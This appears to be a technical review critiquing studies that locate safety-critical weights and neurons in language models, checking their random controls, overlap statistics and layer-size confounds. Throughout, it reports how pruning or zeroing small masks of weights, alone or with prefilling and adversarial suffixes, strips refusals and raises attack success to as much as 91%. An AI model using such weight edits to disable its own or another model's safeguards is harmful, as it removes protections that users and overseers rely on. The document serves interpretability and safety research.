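The set difference makes the final mask slightly uneven again. Suppose the researchers take the top 5% of every row, and the set difference then removes two thirds of those weights in attention and half in the MLP because they also rank high on ordinary instructions. The final mask then covers 1.7% of attention and 2.5% of the MLP. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP would supply 75% of the mask, compared with its 67% share of the block weights. A chart of this mask would show a mild concentration in the MLP caused only by the difference in overlap.

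Orgad and colleagues also used SNIP, but they kept the sign of each score and computed the scores on harmful requests with harmful answers. A negative score means zeroing the weight should make the harmful answer less likely, so they selected the weights with the most negative scores. They then excluded those with high absolute scores on ordinary instructions.

They do not say whether they ranked weights across the whole network or within each module, but they cannot have ranked them within rows. For Llama-3.1-8B, their cut-off selects 0.004% of the weights before the exclusion, which is less than one weight per row (0.16 in a row of 4,096 weights and 0.57 in a down-matrix row of 14,336).

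The two remaining possibilities would produce different masks. Ranking within modules would select weights in proportion to matrix size, about 170 from each key matrix and 2,350 from each gate matrix. If weights were ranked across the network, the number selected from each matrix would depend partly on the scale of its scores. Because these scores are signed, the identity for value and output and for key and query applies to them directly, and a global threshold might favour the value and key matrices. The researchers recorded which weights they pruned in each matrix when they built their control, so publishing the counts would help to settle which ranking they used.

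Karamat and Chamon applied the set difference to Wanda scores without stating the comparison group. In a separate low-rank test, they computed a change to each matrix that suppresses output directions typical of refusals but not of ordinary answers. They then kept only the largest entries of this change, using one global threshold. Attack success was 87% with the full change, 71% with the largest 10% of its entries and 36% with the largest 1%. The number of entries kept in each module depends on the scale of that module's entries, and Karamat and Chamon do not report where the kept entries are.

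### What a random mask would have done

Wei and colleagues compared their set-difference masks with two other targeted masks. One took the highest-scoring refusal weights without excluding any. Removing those weights also stopped the model refusing, but accuracy fell to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give. The other consisted of the attention heads whose activations best separated harmful from harmless requests. At any given accuracy, removing those heads raised attack success less than the set-difference mask did.

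The comparison between the set-difference mask and the attention-head mask changes both how many weights come from each layer and which weights are chosen. The attention-head mask contains only attention weights, while the set-difference mask also includes MLP weights. The set-difference mask's advantage could come from access to the MLP, from a better choice of weights, or from removing individual weights instead of whole heads.

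They did remove weights at random in a different experiment, which tested whether pruning the least safety-relevant weights makes a model safer. Removing 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened safety, so random damage alone can raise attack success. The study does not report how much removing 2 or 3% at random would raise it, so how much of the effect depends on which weights are removed is unknown. The effect is probably too large to come from random damage alone, but a layer-matched control would have measured how much random damage contributed.

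Orgad and colleagues supplied the missing control for their own masks, a random mask matched by module and magnitude. They used 20 ranges of magnitude in each matrix, drew from neighbouring ranges when one ran out, and allowed no overlap with the original mask.

They measured harmful output with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1. An answer needs specific, relevant content to score high, so gibberish does not count as a success. To get past refusals, they used prefilling, which starts the model's answer with a few compliant words, and also disabled refusals by pruning.

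In one test with prefilling, the targeted mask lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 and its accuracy on trivia questions from 0.68 to 0.64. The matched random masks left harmfulness at the unpruned model's level across all three main models and all four attack conditions. They also left general ability unchanged.

Neither the number of weights in each module nor their magnitudes can explain this result, so it holds whether the researchers ranked weights globally or within modules. Three random masks per model are few, but each model had its own targeted mask. If it made no difference which weights a mask selected, the probability that the targeted mask would do best of the four in all three models would be $(1/4)^3$, or about 0.016.

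Still, this control is easy to beat. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.001% is about 80,000 of the eight billion weights, and removing that many at random has almost no effect on any behaviour. A mask chosen for arithmetic or French would probably affect its own task more than a random mask would. Extreme sparsity is not unique to safety either. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work on "super weights", single weights whose removal can cripple a model. They also chose not to match the number of weights per row, because they regard any concentration in particular rows as part of what they are studying. Their control therefore cannot distinguish a mechanism spread over many rows from damage to a few important ones.

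Two further tests address how specific the mask is. In the first, the researchers left the top-scoring weights alone and pruned the next group of the same size, which also reduced harmful output, but by less. The gap was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it widened when they disabled refusals and used prefilling together. The ranking is therefore informative, although the next group may also be distributed differently across layers. In Llama, the top-scoring weights are clearly not the only set that can be pruned to reduce harmful output.

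In the second test, Orgad and colleagues checked whether the same procedure could isolate any ability it targeted. They scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and pruned those that mattered most for factual recall, trying many mask sizes. As factual accuracy fell, the model's ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in step. When they targeted harmful answers instead, harmfulness fell sharply while factual accuracy changed little. This pattern appeared in all three models, so the method does not separate every ability from the rest.

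The comparison may be somewhat unfair to factual recall. The procedure excludes weights that matter for ordinary instructions. Many of these instructions require facts, but the researchers had removed safety-related examples from the dataset. This step could therefore exclude many of the weights most useful for factual recall and few of those most useful for harmful answers. A closer comparison would use a narrow, harmless skill that is equally absent from the ordinary instructions. Orgad and colleagues say that other abilities may turn out to be separable.

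They also ran the matched random control for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad advice starts behaving badly on unrelated questions too. Pruning a targeted mask before this training reduced the spread of bad behavior. Pruning a matched random mask did not, and pruning the mask for harmful answers helped only occasionally. The comparison with the harmful-answer mask is more informative than the one with the random mask, because the targeted and harmful-answer masks both contain weights that matter for some behavior.

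Pruning with the mask for harmful answers also changes refusals. After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70.1% of harmless financial questions, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models mostly answered, but Qwen2.5-14B began 73% of its replies with an apology. More frequent refusals can't explain the whole result, because harmful output also fell sharply when the researchers had disabled refusals. Still, the pruned weights are less specific to harmful answers than the benchmark scores alone suggest.

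Karamat and Chamon leave random and magnitude-based baselines to future work. They also do not report the unmodified model's attack success rate, though Wei and colleagues measured a rate of 0 for the same model in ordinary use. Karamat and Chamon's masks are hundreds of times larger than those of Orgad and colleagues, so we cannot safely assume that random masks of that size have no effect.

### How much overlap chance would produce

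Wei and colleagues also claim that MLP layers separate safety from general ability better than attention layers do. They took the top 5% of weights on refusals and the top 5% on ordinary instructions, and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets in each matrix:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The index is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. It was lower in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices.

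Layer size cannot explain this difference. Two random sets that each cover 5% of a matrix would share 0.25% of it and together cover 9.75%, which gives an index of about 0.026 for a matrix of any size. Ranking within rows keeps this baseline constant because it selects the same percentage of every matrix. Under a global threshold, the percentage would vary between modules, and so would the index expected by chance.

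The average index for the whole model can be calculated from the mask sizes in the study. Removing one 5% set from the other left 2.41% of the weights, so the two sets share 2.59% and together cover 7.41%. The index is therefore $2.59/7.41 \approx 0.35$, nearly 14 times the chance level. The MLP may separate the two sets better than attention does, but across the whole model, just over half of the top refusal weights are also top weights for ordinary instructions.

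Some of this overlap has little to do with behaviour. Both scores contain the weight's magnitude, so a large weight tends to rank high on any text. So does a weight whose inputs are always large. If these factors are weaker in the MLP, its index would be lower even if the MLP played no special role in safety.

Random error could also lower the index. Wei and colleagues computed their scores from 128 sampled examples. If MLP scores vary more from sample to sample, the two sets would share fewer MLP weights for that reason alone. Comparing two separate samples of refusals would reveal this. If that comparison also gave an MLP index of about 0.35, an index of 0.35 between refusals and ordinary instructions would not be evidence of separation.

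A second check would replace the refusals with another narrow kind of text, such as recipes. Refusals closely resemble one another, while general instructions cover many subjects, so any uniform set of texts might overlap less with them in the MLP than in attention.

For their second piece of evidence, they found the 100 most important output directions of each matrix for each dataset and measured how similar the two sets were. Similarity was again lower in the MLP. Size does not explain this finding either. The gate and up matrices of Llama-2-7B have 11,008 outputs, compared with 4,096 for the attention matrices, and random directions overlap less in a larger space. But the gate and up matrices have only 4,096 inputs, so their outputs can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. Expected similarity for random directions within that range is $100/4{,}096$, or about 0.024, for every module.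 The concerns about narrow text and sampling error still apply.

For much smaller masks, the same index can be far above chance. Orgad and colleagues compared their masks for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it. They found indices below 0.033 and described the masks as largely disjoint. That description is accurate, since an index of 0.03 would mean that each mask shares about 6% of its weights with the other. But two random masks of 0.001% would have an index of about 0.000005. An index of 0.03 is close to chance for the 5% sets of Wei and colleagues, but for these masks it is thousands of times the chance level, too high to be a coincidence.

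They handled this better when comparing kinds of harm, because they used a mask for trivia questions as a baseline in the same layers. Within each layer, masks for two harm categories, such as malware and physical harm, overlapped substantially, while a harm mask and the trivia mask hardly overlapped. The researchers also tested the shared weights directly by pruning one category's mask, which reduced harmful answers in other categories even after they had removed examples that belonged to both.

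Their comparison with the older method is harder to interpret. For Llama-3.1-8B, they built one refusal mask with a signed score and another, about 2,600 times larger, with the method of Wei and colleagues. Neither is the mask for harmful answers. They report an overlap of 0.02% and call it near zero, but do not say what the 0.02% is a percentage of.

If the 0.02% overlap is a Jaccard index, about half of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one, compared with roughly 1 to 3% by chance. The index could be at most about $1/2{,}600$, or 0.038%, even if the larger mask contained all of the smaller one. If 0.02% is instead a share of the smaller mask, the two masks have almost nothing in common. The figure supports neither conclusion until the denominator is known.

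### Zeroing part of a mask at a time

An evenly spread mask can still have its effect in one part of the network. Orgad and colleagues looked for that part by zeroing only the masked weights within a range of consecutive blocks. They counted a range as successful if pruning it gave an average StrongREJECT score within 0.05 of the full mask's score.

The refusal experiments used masks from the method of Wei and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying the mask to five of the 32 blocks was enough to produce its full effect, with a score of 0.72 compared with 0.69 for the full mask. The two Qwen models needed six of 48 blocks and seven of 64. The blocks within each model are equal in size, so size cannot explain which blocks mattered. If the masks kept the original method's ranking of weights within each row, a plot of the mask across depth would have looked almost flat, even though a few blocks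 produced its whole effect.

They found no such short run for the masks that target harmful answers, and they conclude that the weights behind these answers are more spread out than those behind refusals. The Llama results, measured with refusals disabled and prefilling added, are less clear than this summary suggests.

| Part of the mask zeroed in Llama-3.1-8B | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
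| All 32 blocks | 0.35 |
| First 16 blocks | 0.41 |
| Last 16 blocks | 0.67 |
| Best run of 16 blocks | 0.32 |
| Best run of 8 blocks | 0.61 |

Zeroing the selected weights in the first half of the blocks missed the limit of 0.40 by 0.01, while zeroing those in the second half had no measurable effect. The effect in this model is therefore concentrated in the earlier blocks, although producing it requires zeroing weights in more than eight of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, neither half came close to matching the effect of the full mask, which is better evidence that the effect is spread broadly across blocks.

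Mask size also differs between the two searches. The refusal mask was thousands of times larger than the harmful-answer mask, so a five-block slice of it would still contain roughly 400 times as many weights as the whole harmful-answer mask. A slice of a tiny mask might fail because it removes too few weights. Orgad and colleagues had already built a refusal mask similar in size to the harmful-answer mask. Running the same search with it would show whether refusals remain confined to a few blocks when both masks are similarly small.

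### Whether the down matrices stand out

Karamat and Chamon zeroed parts of their mask by module instead of by depth. They tested 100 harmful requests, with and without adversarial suffixes, and measured general ability with tinyBenchmarks, a shortened set of standard tests on which the unmodified model's accuracy was 52.2%.

| Part of the mask zeroed | Share of the model | Attack success | With adversarial suffix | Accuracy |
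|---|---|---|---|---|
| All modules | 2.95% | 91% | 97% | 47.1% |
| MLP | 1.87% | 86% | 94% | 49.7% |
| Down and output | 0.23% | 58% | 60% | 51.3% |
| Down | 0.19% | 53% | 56% | 51.6% |
| Output | 0.04% | 20% | 14% | 52.0% |

They describe the down matrices as the most prominent safety-sensitive component and the output matrices as a smaller contributor. But they zeroed 4.75 times as many weights in the down matrices. Size explains much of that difference, since a down matrix in Llama-2-7B has 2.7 times as many weights as an output matrix. It leaves a factor of about 1.8 unexplained, or between 1.5 and 2.1 allowing for rounding in the published percentages.

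Subtraction gives the figures for the other modules, because the smaller masks are parts of the full one. These figures are recalculated from the published percentages and the dimensions of Llama-2-7B.

| Modules | Share of the model zeroed | Share of these modules zeroed | Share of the mask | Size share | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 1.04% | 4.4% | 35% | 25% | 1.42 |
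| Output | 0.04% | 0.5% | 1% | 8% | 0.16 |
| Gate and up | 1.68% | 3.9% | 57% | 45% | 1.28 |
| Down | 0.19% | 0.9% | 6% | 22% | 0.29 |

The down matrices supply less than a third of the weights that their size predicts. The mask is concentrated in the matrices that read a block's input and includes very few weights from the two that write its results back, the down and output matrices. We can't tell why without the comparison group. If the researchers used a global threshold, the down and output matrices might have lower Wanda scores. If they ranked within rows, the set difference must have excluded more weights from these matrices because more of them also mattered for ordinary instructions.

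The case for the down matrices therefore has to rest on the effect of zeroing their weights. Zeroing nearly 13 million of them, or 0.19% of the model, raised attack success to 53% and barely changed accuracy. With 100 requests, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 53% is clearly above zero but not distinguishable from the 58% for the down and output matrices together.

The comparison with the output matrices is much weaker. Attack success per weight removed was higher for output, at 5 percentage points for each 0.01% of the model, compared with 2.8 for down. The lower total for output could therefore reflect the smaller number of weights removed. The higher rate does not show that output is more important, since the first weights removed may have the largest effect.

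Karamat and Chamon report no separate results for the gate, up, query, key or value matrices, which together make up 92% of the mask. Zeroing gate weights amounting to 0.19% of the model might have worked just as well. In the low-rank test, the down matrices were the only module type tested alone, and changing them fully gave an attack success rate of 51%, compared with 77% for the whole MLP. Both methods show that editing the down matrices weakens refusals, but neither shows that these matrices matter more than the others.

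Two further tests would make the comparison fairer. One would zero the same number of masked weights in each of the seven modules, at most the roughly 2.7 million available in the output matrices, and compare each result with that of a random mask matched by module and magnitude. The other would zero 13 million weights drawn at random from the full mask. If that also raised attack success to about 53%, the down matrices would be no more important than the rest of the mask.

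## Checking claims about safety neurons

Some researchers select whole neurons instead of individual weights. The share of a model's neurons that they report is enough to restore or disrupt its refusals ranges from 0.014% to 5.7%. This 400-fold range is partly because researchers differ in what they count as a neuron, what they do to the selected neurons and what they accept as a change in behaviour.

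### What each percentage counts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of the same model, one trained to follow instructions and one trained further to prefer harmless answers. Their neurons are MLP activation units. They ran both versions on the same generated text and scored each unit by how far its two activations differed:

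$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i(t)-a'_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ and $a'_i(t)$ are the activations of unit $i$ in the two versions at token $t$, and $T$ is the number of generated tokens. The researchers took the 20,000 highest-scoring units in each of three models and tested them with activation patching. While a less safe version wrote answers, they replaced these units' activations at every token with those of the safer version.

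In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a neuron as a row or column of an attention or MLP weight matrix. They score each neuron by how much the model's internal representation changes when the neuron's weights are set to zero, and they keep only neurons that matter for every harmful request in a set.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) returns to MLP activation units. Its method, contrastive neuron attribution, compares each unit's average activation on harmful and harmless prompts. It selects the 0.1% of units across all blocks with the largest absolute difference, excluding units that are highly active on almost any prompt. The researchers then set the selected activations to zero while the model runs.

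Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a method called perturbation probing in *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*. The method needs two forward passes per prompt. The team used it to identify 50 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B that control the form of the model's refusals.

| Method and model | Reported share | Share of what | What the researchers did |
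|---|---|---|---|
| Activation contrast, Llama-2-7B | 5.7% | 352,256 MLP activation units | Replaced activations with a safer model's |
| Change after removal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | About 0.5% | Rows and columns in attention and the MLP | Set weights to zero |
| Contrastive neuron attribution, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 458,752 MLP activation units | Set activations to zero |
| Perturbation probing, Qwen3-4B | 0.014% | 350,208 feed-forward neurons | Removed the neurons |

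The same number of neurons can be a different percentage of each model's total. The 20,000 neurons are 5.7% of the total in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1% is 459 neurons if the search covered all 32 layers. Herring and colleagues list the model as having only 16 layers, in which case 0.1% would be 229 neurons.

Researchers sometimes compare these percentages as if they had the same denominator. Zhao and colleagues describe Chen and colleagues' result as 5% of parameters, but it is a percentage of MLP units. Each unit in Llama-2-7B has 12,288 weights, so 20,000 units have 246 million weights, or about 3.6% of the model.

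### What the random controls rule out

Chen and colleagues measured safety with a trained scoring model that gives lower numbers to safer answers. Patching their 20,000 units lowered the instruction-trained Llama-2-7B's score from −2.4 to −12.0. The version with full safety training scored −11.8. They also patched random units, matching the number in each layer, and found no effect. Since all the candidates are MLP units, this control also matches the number in each module. How the units are distributed across layers therefore can't explain the result.

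The control is still easy to beat, because safety training barely changed most units. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 of the 341,248 units across 31 of the model's 32 blocks had a change score above 0.1. Replacing an activation with nearly the same value does almost nothing, so replacing the activations of random units was unlikely to make the model safer.

A stricter comparison uses units that change under some other kind of training. Chen and colleagues also trained models to be more helpful, and about 15,000 of the top 20,000 units were the same as for harmlessness. Two random sets of that size would share about 1,100 units in Llama-2-7B. Replacing the shared units' activations in the safety-trained Llama-2-7B with those from the helpfulness-trained model worsened its safety score by 9.7. The top harmlessness units clearly affect safety, but most of them are also involved in helpfulness. They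 overlapped much less with the units for reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues tested removal directly. They averaged attack success over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Unmodified | Safety neurons removed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 87.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 82.8% | 21.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 86.5% | 38.6% |

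General damage is an unlikely explanation. Removing the safety neurons from Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered its average accuracy on two general tests from 36.5% to 34.8%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 35.6%.

But they describe matching only the number of neurons, and 77% of the safety neurons in this model are in attention. If they drew the random neurons evenly from all the rows of the block matrices, only about 39% would be in attention. Random attention neurons from the same blocks might have a larger effect. A control that also matched the share of neurons in each module would test this.

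Herring and colleagues compared their method mainly with one that steers a layer's whole output, and they included no random-neuron control in their main experiments. Zeroing 0.1% of MLP activations lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. It more than halved refusals in six of the eight chat models. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within one point on average.

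Two details make the size of this effect uncertain. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of the benchmark's prompts in one experiment and 43.4% in another. Herring and colleagues attribute such gaps to the smaller set of prompts they used to find neurons in the second experiment, but that choice can't affect an unmodified model. Fewer refusals also did not always mean more harmful answers. On a rubric that scores the content of responses, the Llama models' scores rose by an average of only 6%, compared with 31% for the Qwen models.

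For Qwen3-4B, Unit 42 reports that removing the 50 neurons changed the response format on 80% of 520 harmful prompts. This percentage is not an attack success rate, because a response can change format without becoming harmful. The summary does not compare this result with removing 50 random neurons, although removing that many out of 350,208 would almost certainly change little. A more informative control would be to remove the 50 neurons that the same method finds for a harmless stock phrase, such as a standard greeting. If this disrupted the greeting just as strongly, the concentration of the effect in a few neurons would be a property of formulaic text rather than of safety.

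### Late clusters and activation scale

Herring and colleagues found that the safety neurons they identified were concentrated in roughly the last tenth of the layers. All the candidates are MLP units in blocks of equal width, so layer size can't explain this concentration.

Activation scale can affect which units rank highest, because the method ranks raw differences. Suppose a unit in a late block averages 20 on harmless prompts and 22 on harmful ones, while a unit in an early block averages 0.2 and 1.2. The late unit ranks higher because its difference is 2 and the early unit's is 1, even though the late unit's activation rose by only 10% and the early unit's rose sixfold. The root-mean-square score of Chen and colleagues also depends on activation scale.

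Multiplying a block's up matrix by ten and dividing its down matrix by ten leaves the block's output unchanged but makes every raw activation difference in it ten times larger. Many more of its units would then rank in the top 0.1%, although zeroing any given unit would have the same effect as before.

There is a reasonable case for using raw differences. A highly active unit usually contributes more to the MLP's output, so zeroing it changes more. That contribution also depends on the unit's column in the down matrix, $w_j$. Ranking units by

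$$|\delta_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference in average activation, would include both factors and would not change under rescaling. If the late cluster survived this change of score, an arbitrary choice of scale between the two matrices could not be the cause. A general growth in activity with depth still could.

Herring and colleagues also found a late cluster in base models, which have not been trained to refuse. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of harmful prompts, and 2% after they zeroed its cluster. They conclude that the late structure exists before safety training, and that the training turns it into a gate for refusals. The base-model results support this reading, but a similar cluster would also appear if activations grow with depth in both the base and safety-trained versions.

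In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, some scores concentrate in late layers even without harmful prompts. Eswar and colleagues scored rows on Wikipedia text and found that magnitude and Wanda scores rise towards late layers, while LRP and integrated gradients scores do not. Because the location depends on the score, a study that uses only one score cannot establish the location.

Studies of Llama-2-7B disagree in the same way. Chen and colleagues found safety neurons mostly in its deep layers. Zhao and colleagues found that removing safety neurons from the first ten of 32 layers almost completely stopped the chat version from refusing. When they started from the last layer instead, they had to remove nearly all the safety neurons to get the same effect. The two studies differ in how they define neurons, how they score them and how their models were trained, but the removal test is stronger evidence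 of where an edit has an effect than the positions of high-scoring neurons.

### Shares of attention and MLP neurons

Layer size also matters when a study compares attention with the MLP. Gate and up rows make up 77.6% of Eswar and colleagues' refusal mask for Llama-3.1-8B, but their enrichment ratio is only 1.16.

The ranking method makes even this small excess hard to interpret. It compares each row's percentile rank within a layer on harmful requests with its rank on harmless ones. If "layer" means a single matrix, every matrix has the same proportion of high ranks on each kind of request. A matrix can then supply more of the mask only if its two rankings agree less, which creates more large differences in rank.

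Slightly more disagreement between the two rankings in the gate and up matrices than elsewhere would be enough to produce the reported 77.6%. If the rank differences follow a normal distribution, and we ignore the penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text, a correlation of 0.80 in those matrices and 0.83 elsewhere would suffice. The gap could reflect rows specialised for harmful requests or noisier scores, since each ranking came from only 64 requests. Building a mask from the difference between two random halves of the harmful requests would show how large an excess arises from noise alone.

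Size explains much less of the 77% attention share that Zhao and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They point out that attention has fewer than half as many parameters as the MLP. Attention has 33% of the block weights and 39% of the rows, which gives enrichment ratios of about 2.3 and 2.0.

However, the scores behind the 77% are on different scales. For an MLP neuron, the score measures how much removing the neuron changes the MLP's output. For a query or key neuron, it measures how much removal changes the attention pattern, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. Using one threshold for both would compare quantities in different units. Rescaling the MLP's output could then change the share of selected neurons in attention and the MLP, even if the model handled harmful requests the same way.

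### What a fixed count does to small matrices

The paper describes a threshold for selecting neurons, but the released code apparently selects a fixed number from each matrix. For their replication in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used the settings from that code, which select the top 1,000 neurons in each query, key and value matrix and the top 2,000 in each up and down matrix.

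The effect of these counts depends on whether an attention neuron is an output row or an input column. The paper's definition allows either, but its equations remove one output dimension of the queries and keys at a time, which suggests output rows. In the table, attention neurons therefore count as output rows, and the up and down neurons count as MLP activation units.

| Module | Count selected | Llama-2-7B: candidates | Share selected | Llama-3-8B: candidates | Share selected |
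|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1,000 | 4,096 | 24% | 4,096 | 24% |
| Key | 1,000 | 4,096 | 24% | 1,024 | 98% |
| Value | 1,000 | 4,096 | 24% | 1,024 | 98% |
| Up | 2,000 | 11,008 | 18% | 14,336 | 14% |
| Down | 2,000 | 11,008 | 18% | 14,336 | 14% |

On this reading, the rule selects almost every key and value neuron in Llama-3-8B, regardless of their scores. If attention neurons are input columns instead, each of the three attention matrices has 4,096 candidates in both models, and the rule selects 24% of each.

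Those selections are for a single request, but a safety neuron has to be selected for every request in the set, which favours modules with a high selection rate. If the ranking for each request were random and independent of the others, attention in Llama-2-7B would supply 43% of the neurons selected for one request, 50% of those selected for both requests in a set of two, and 77% of those selected for every request in a set of six.

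The match with the reported 77% is a coincidence, since six random rankings would leave only about three neurons per block. Real rankings resemble one another, so they leave far more. But the example shows that a small difference in selection rates, 24% against 18%, can become a large difference in the final mask even if the scores are meaningless.

The published Llama-3-8B mask may not have come from the 98% version of the rule. If most selected key and value neurons were selected for every request, they would make up nearly 6% of all candidates, but Zhao and colleagues report removing about 0.5%. Either most of these neurons are not selected for at least one request, or the axis or settings differ. Publishing the number of selected neurons in each matrix would settle this.

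### Whether ten datasets find the same region

If a safety region is a fixed part of a model, different sets of harmful requests should lead to roughly the same weights or neurons. Li and colleagues tested four published methods this way. They ran each method on its original dataset and nine others of the same size, then measured the Jaccard index of the ten resulting regions. This is the number of weights or neurons found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one.

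The methods work at different scales. The SNIP and Wanda scores of Wei and colleagues select individual weights. SafeNeuron is their name for the method of Zhao and colleagues. NLSR selects weights in LoRA matrices, which are small matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product adjusts a weight matrix during fine-tuning. SafeLayer searches for a run of consecutive middle blocks.

| Method | Models | Share selected | Overlap of ten regions | After removing general-use items |
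|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Four chat models | 1% to 9% of each matrix | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Four chat models | 1% to 9% of each matrix | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Four chat models | Fixed count per request | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% of each LoRA matrix | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR | Mistral-7B | 20% of each LoRA matrix | 0.01 | 0.001 |

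Li and colleagues could not identify a region with SafeLayer. Harmful and harmless prompts separated in the middle layers on every dataset, but the tests meant to locate the exact layers gave different peaks on different datasets.

They conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. An index of 0.29 does look low next to the ideal value of 1, but its meaning depends on what chance would produce. If $D$ random regions each contain a share $q$ of the candidates, an item is in all of them with probability $q^D$ and in at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^D$. The expected index is therefore about

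$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{q^D}{1-(1-q)^D}.$$

The overlap expected by chance among ten random sets is about $10^{-19}$ when each set contains 1% of the weights, $6\times10^{-11}$ at 9%, and $10^{-7}$ at the 20% that NLSR selects. Even the lowest value in the table is thousands of times higher than chance.

An index over ten sets can also be low even when the regions mostly overlap. Suppose 80% of each region is the same across datasets and the remaining 20% is unrelated. The index would be 0.67 for any two regions but only 0.29 for all ten. More generally, if ten equally large regions have an index of 0.29, between 31% and 80% of each region is common to all ten.

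### Correcting for selection density

The simple formula assumes that a method selects the same share of every module, as SNIP and Wanda did here before the removal of general-use weights. With unequal shares, the calculation has to add up the modules separately. If module $m$ has $n_m$ candidates and the method selects a share $q_m$ of them,

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{\sum_m n_m\,q_m^D}{\sum_m n_m\big(1-(1-q_m)^D\big)}.$$

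With the fixed counts for Llama-3-8B, the rule selects 7,000 of the 34,816 candidates in a block, or 20%. This again assumes that attention neurons are output rows, and that the top neurons are selected once per dataset, without having to appear for every request.

| Expected overlap of random regions | From the overall share of 20% | From each module's own share |
|---|---|---|
| Two datasets | 0.11 | 0.25 |
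| Ten datasets | 0.0000001 | 0.057 |

With ten datasets, the calculation based on the overall share underestimates the overlap by a factor of more than 400,000. About 1,600 neurons would appear in all ten random regions, nearly all of them in the key and value matrices. A researcher who used the overall share as the baseline would report a highly significant, stable safety region in those matrices.

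The same counts would distort the removal of general-use neurons. If the general-use region also contained 1,000 of the 1,024 key neurons, at most 24 could remain in the safety region, however important the others were for refusals. Reporting each module's overlap next to its own chance level would reveal both problems. The chance level needs recalculating after the removal, because the remaining shares differ between modules even for SNIP and Wanda.

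### Two readings of the overlap

Random sets are a weak baseline for SNIP and Wanda because large weights tend to rank high on any text. The high overlap relative to chance therefore does not prove that a stable safety region exists.

Eswar and colleagues showed that a stable ranking can be a poor one. They ranked rows of Llama-3.1-8B using 8 text samples and then 128. When they ranked rows by average activation, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.994, but zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows raised perplexity to about 140,000. Rankings by integrated gradients were less stable, with a correlation of 0.965, but the same zeroing gave a perplexity of 98. Wanda's higher overlap in the ten-dataset test is therefore not a reason to prefer its safety region to SNIP's.

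Overlap with ordinary instructions is a better baseline. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the mask sizes published by Wei and colleagues imply an overlap index of about 0.35 between the top 5% of SNIP weights for refusals and the top 5% for ordinary instructions. At the same cut-off, Li and colleagues report an index of 0.36 across all ten of their safety datasets. An index over ten sets can't exceed the index of any two of them, so each pair of safety regions has an index of at least 0.36, and probably much higher. Safety datasets therefore seem to overlap more with one another than with ordinary instructions, although the two studies used different data.

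The drop after removing general-use weights is harder to interpret. Suppose ten regions contain 1,000 distinct weights in total, 300 of which are in all ten. If the general-use set contains 200 of these common weights and 200 of the others, removing it lowers the index from 0.30 to 0.17, close to several of the SNIP results. All ten regions would still have 100 weights in common. The lower index shows that much of the agreement came from weights that also matter for ordinary text, but some of the remaining common weights could still be specific to safety.

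Other results also suggest that the regions depend on the data. Nine of the datasets came from one collection, and with SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding the last of these lowered the overlap by only 3.3%. The original dataset came from elsewhere, and adding it last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. For datasets limited to one kind of harm, SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more when the requests had similar meanings, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

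NLSR's low overlap may have a different cause. Many pairs of LoRA matrices have the same product, because $BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $R$. Two training runs could therefore make the same change to the model even if the largest entries of their LoRA matrices are in different positions. Comparing the products $BA$ would avoid this problem.

Overlap alone doesn't show whether the methods found a stable region with a blurred edge or a set of weights that shifts with the data. Li and colleagues measured which items the methods selected, but not what happens when a model loses the items selected with all ten datasets. A direct test would compare removing only those common items with removing the same number from each module, chosen from items selected with only some datasets. If both removals weakened refusals equally, the common items would have no special role, even if the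 overlap were far above chance.

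## Checking claims about sparse fine-tuning and frozen weights

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, and it can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. Researchers have asked which weights this training changes, which weights developers should protect, and which they could edit afterwards to repair the damage. Layer size affects the answer to each question differently.

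| Claim | How layer size or scale can enter | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning damages safety by changing few weights | A cut-off on the size of a change finds more changed weights in some modules because their weights are larger or smaller | Compare with training that leaves refusals intact, counting changes in each module |
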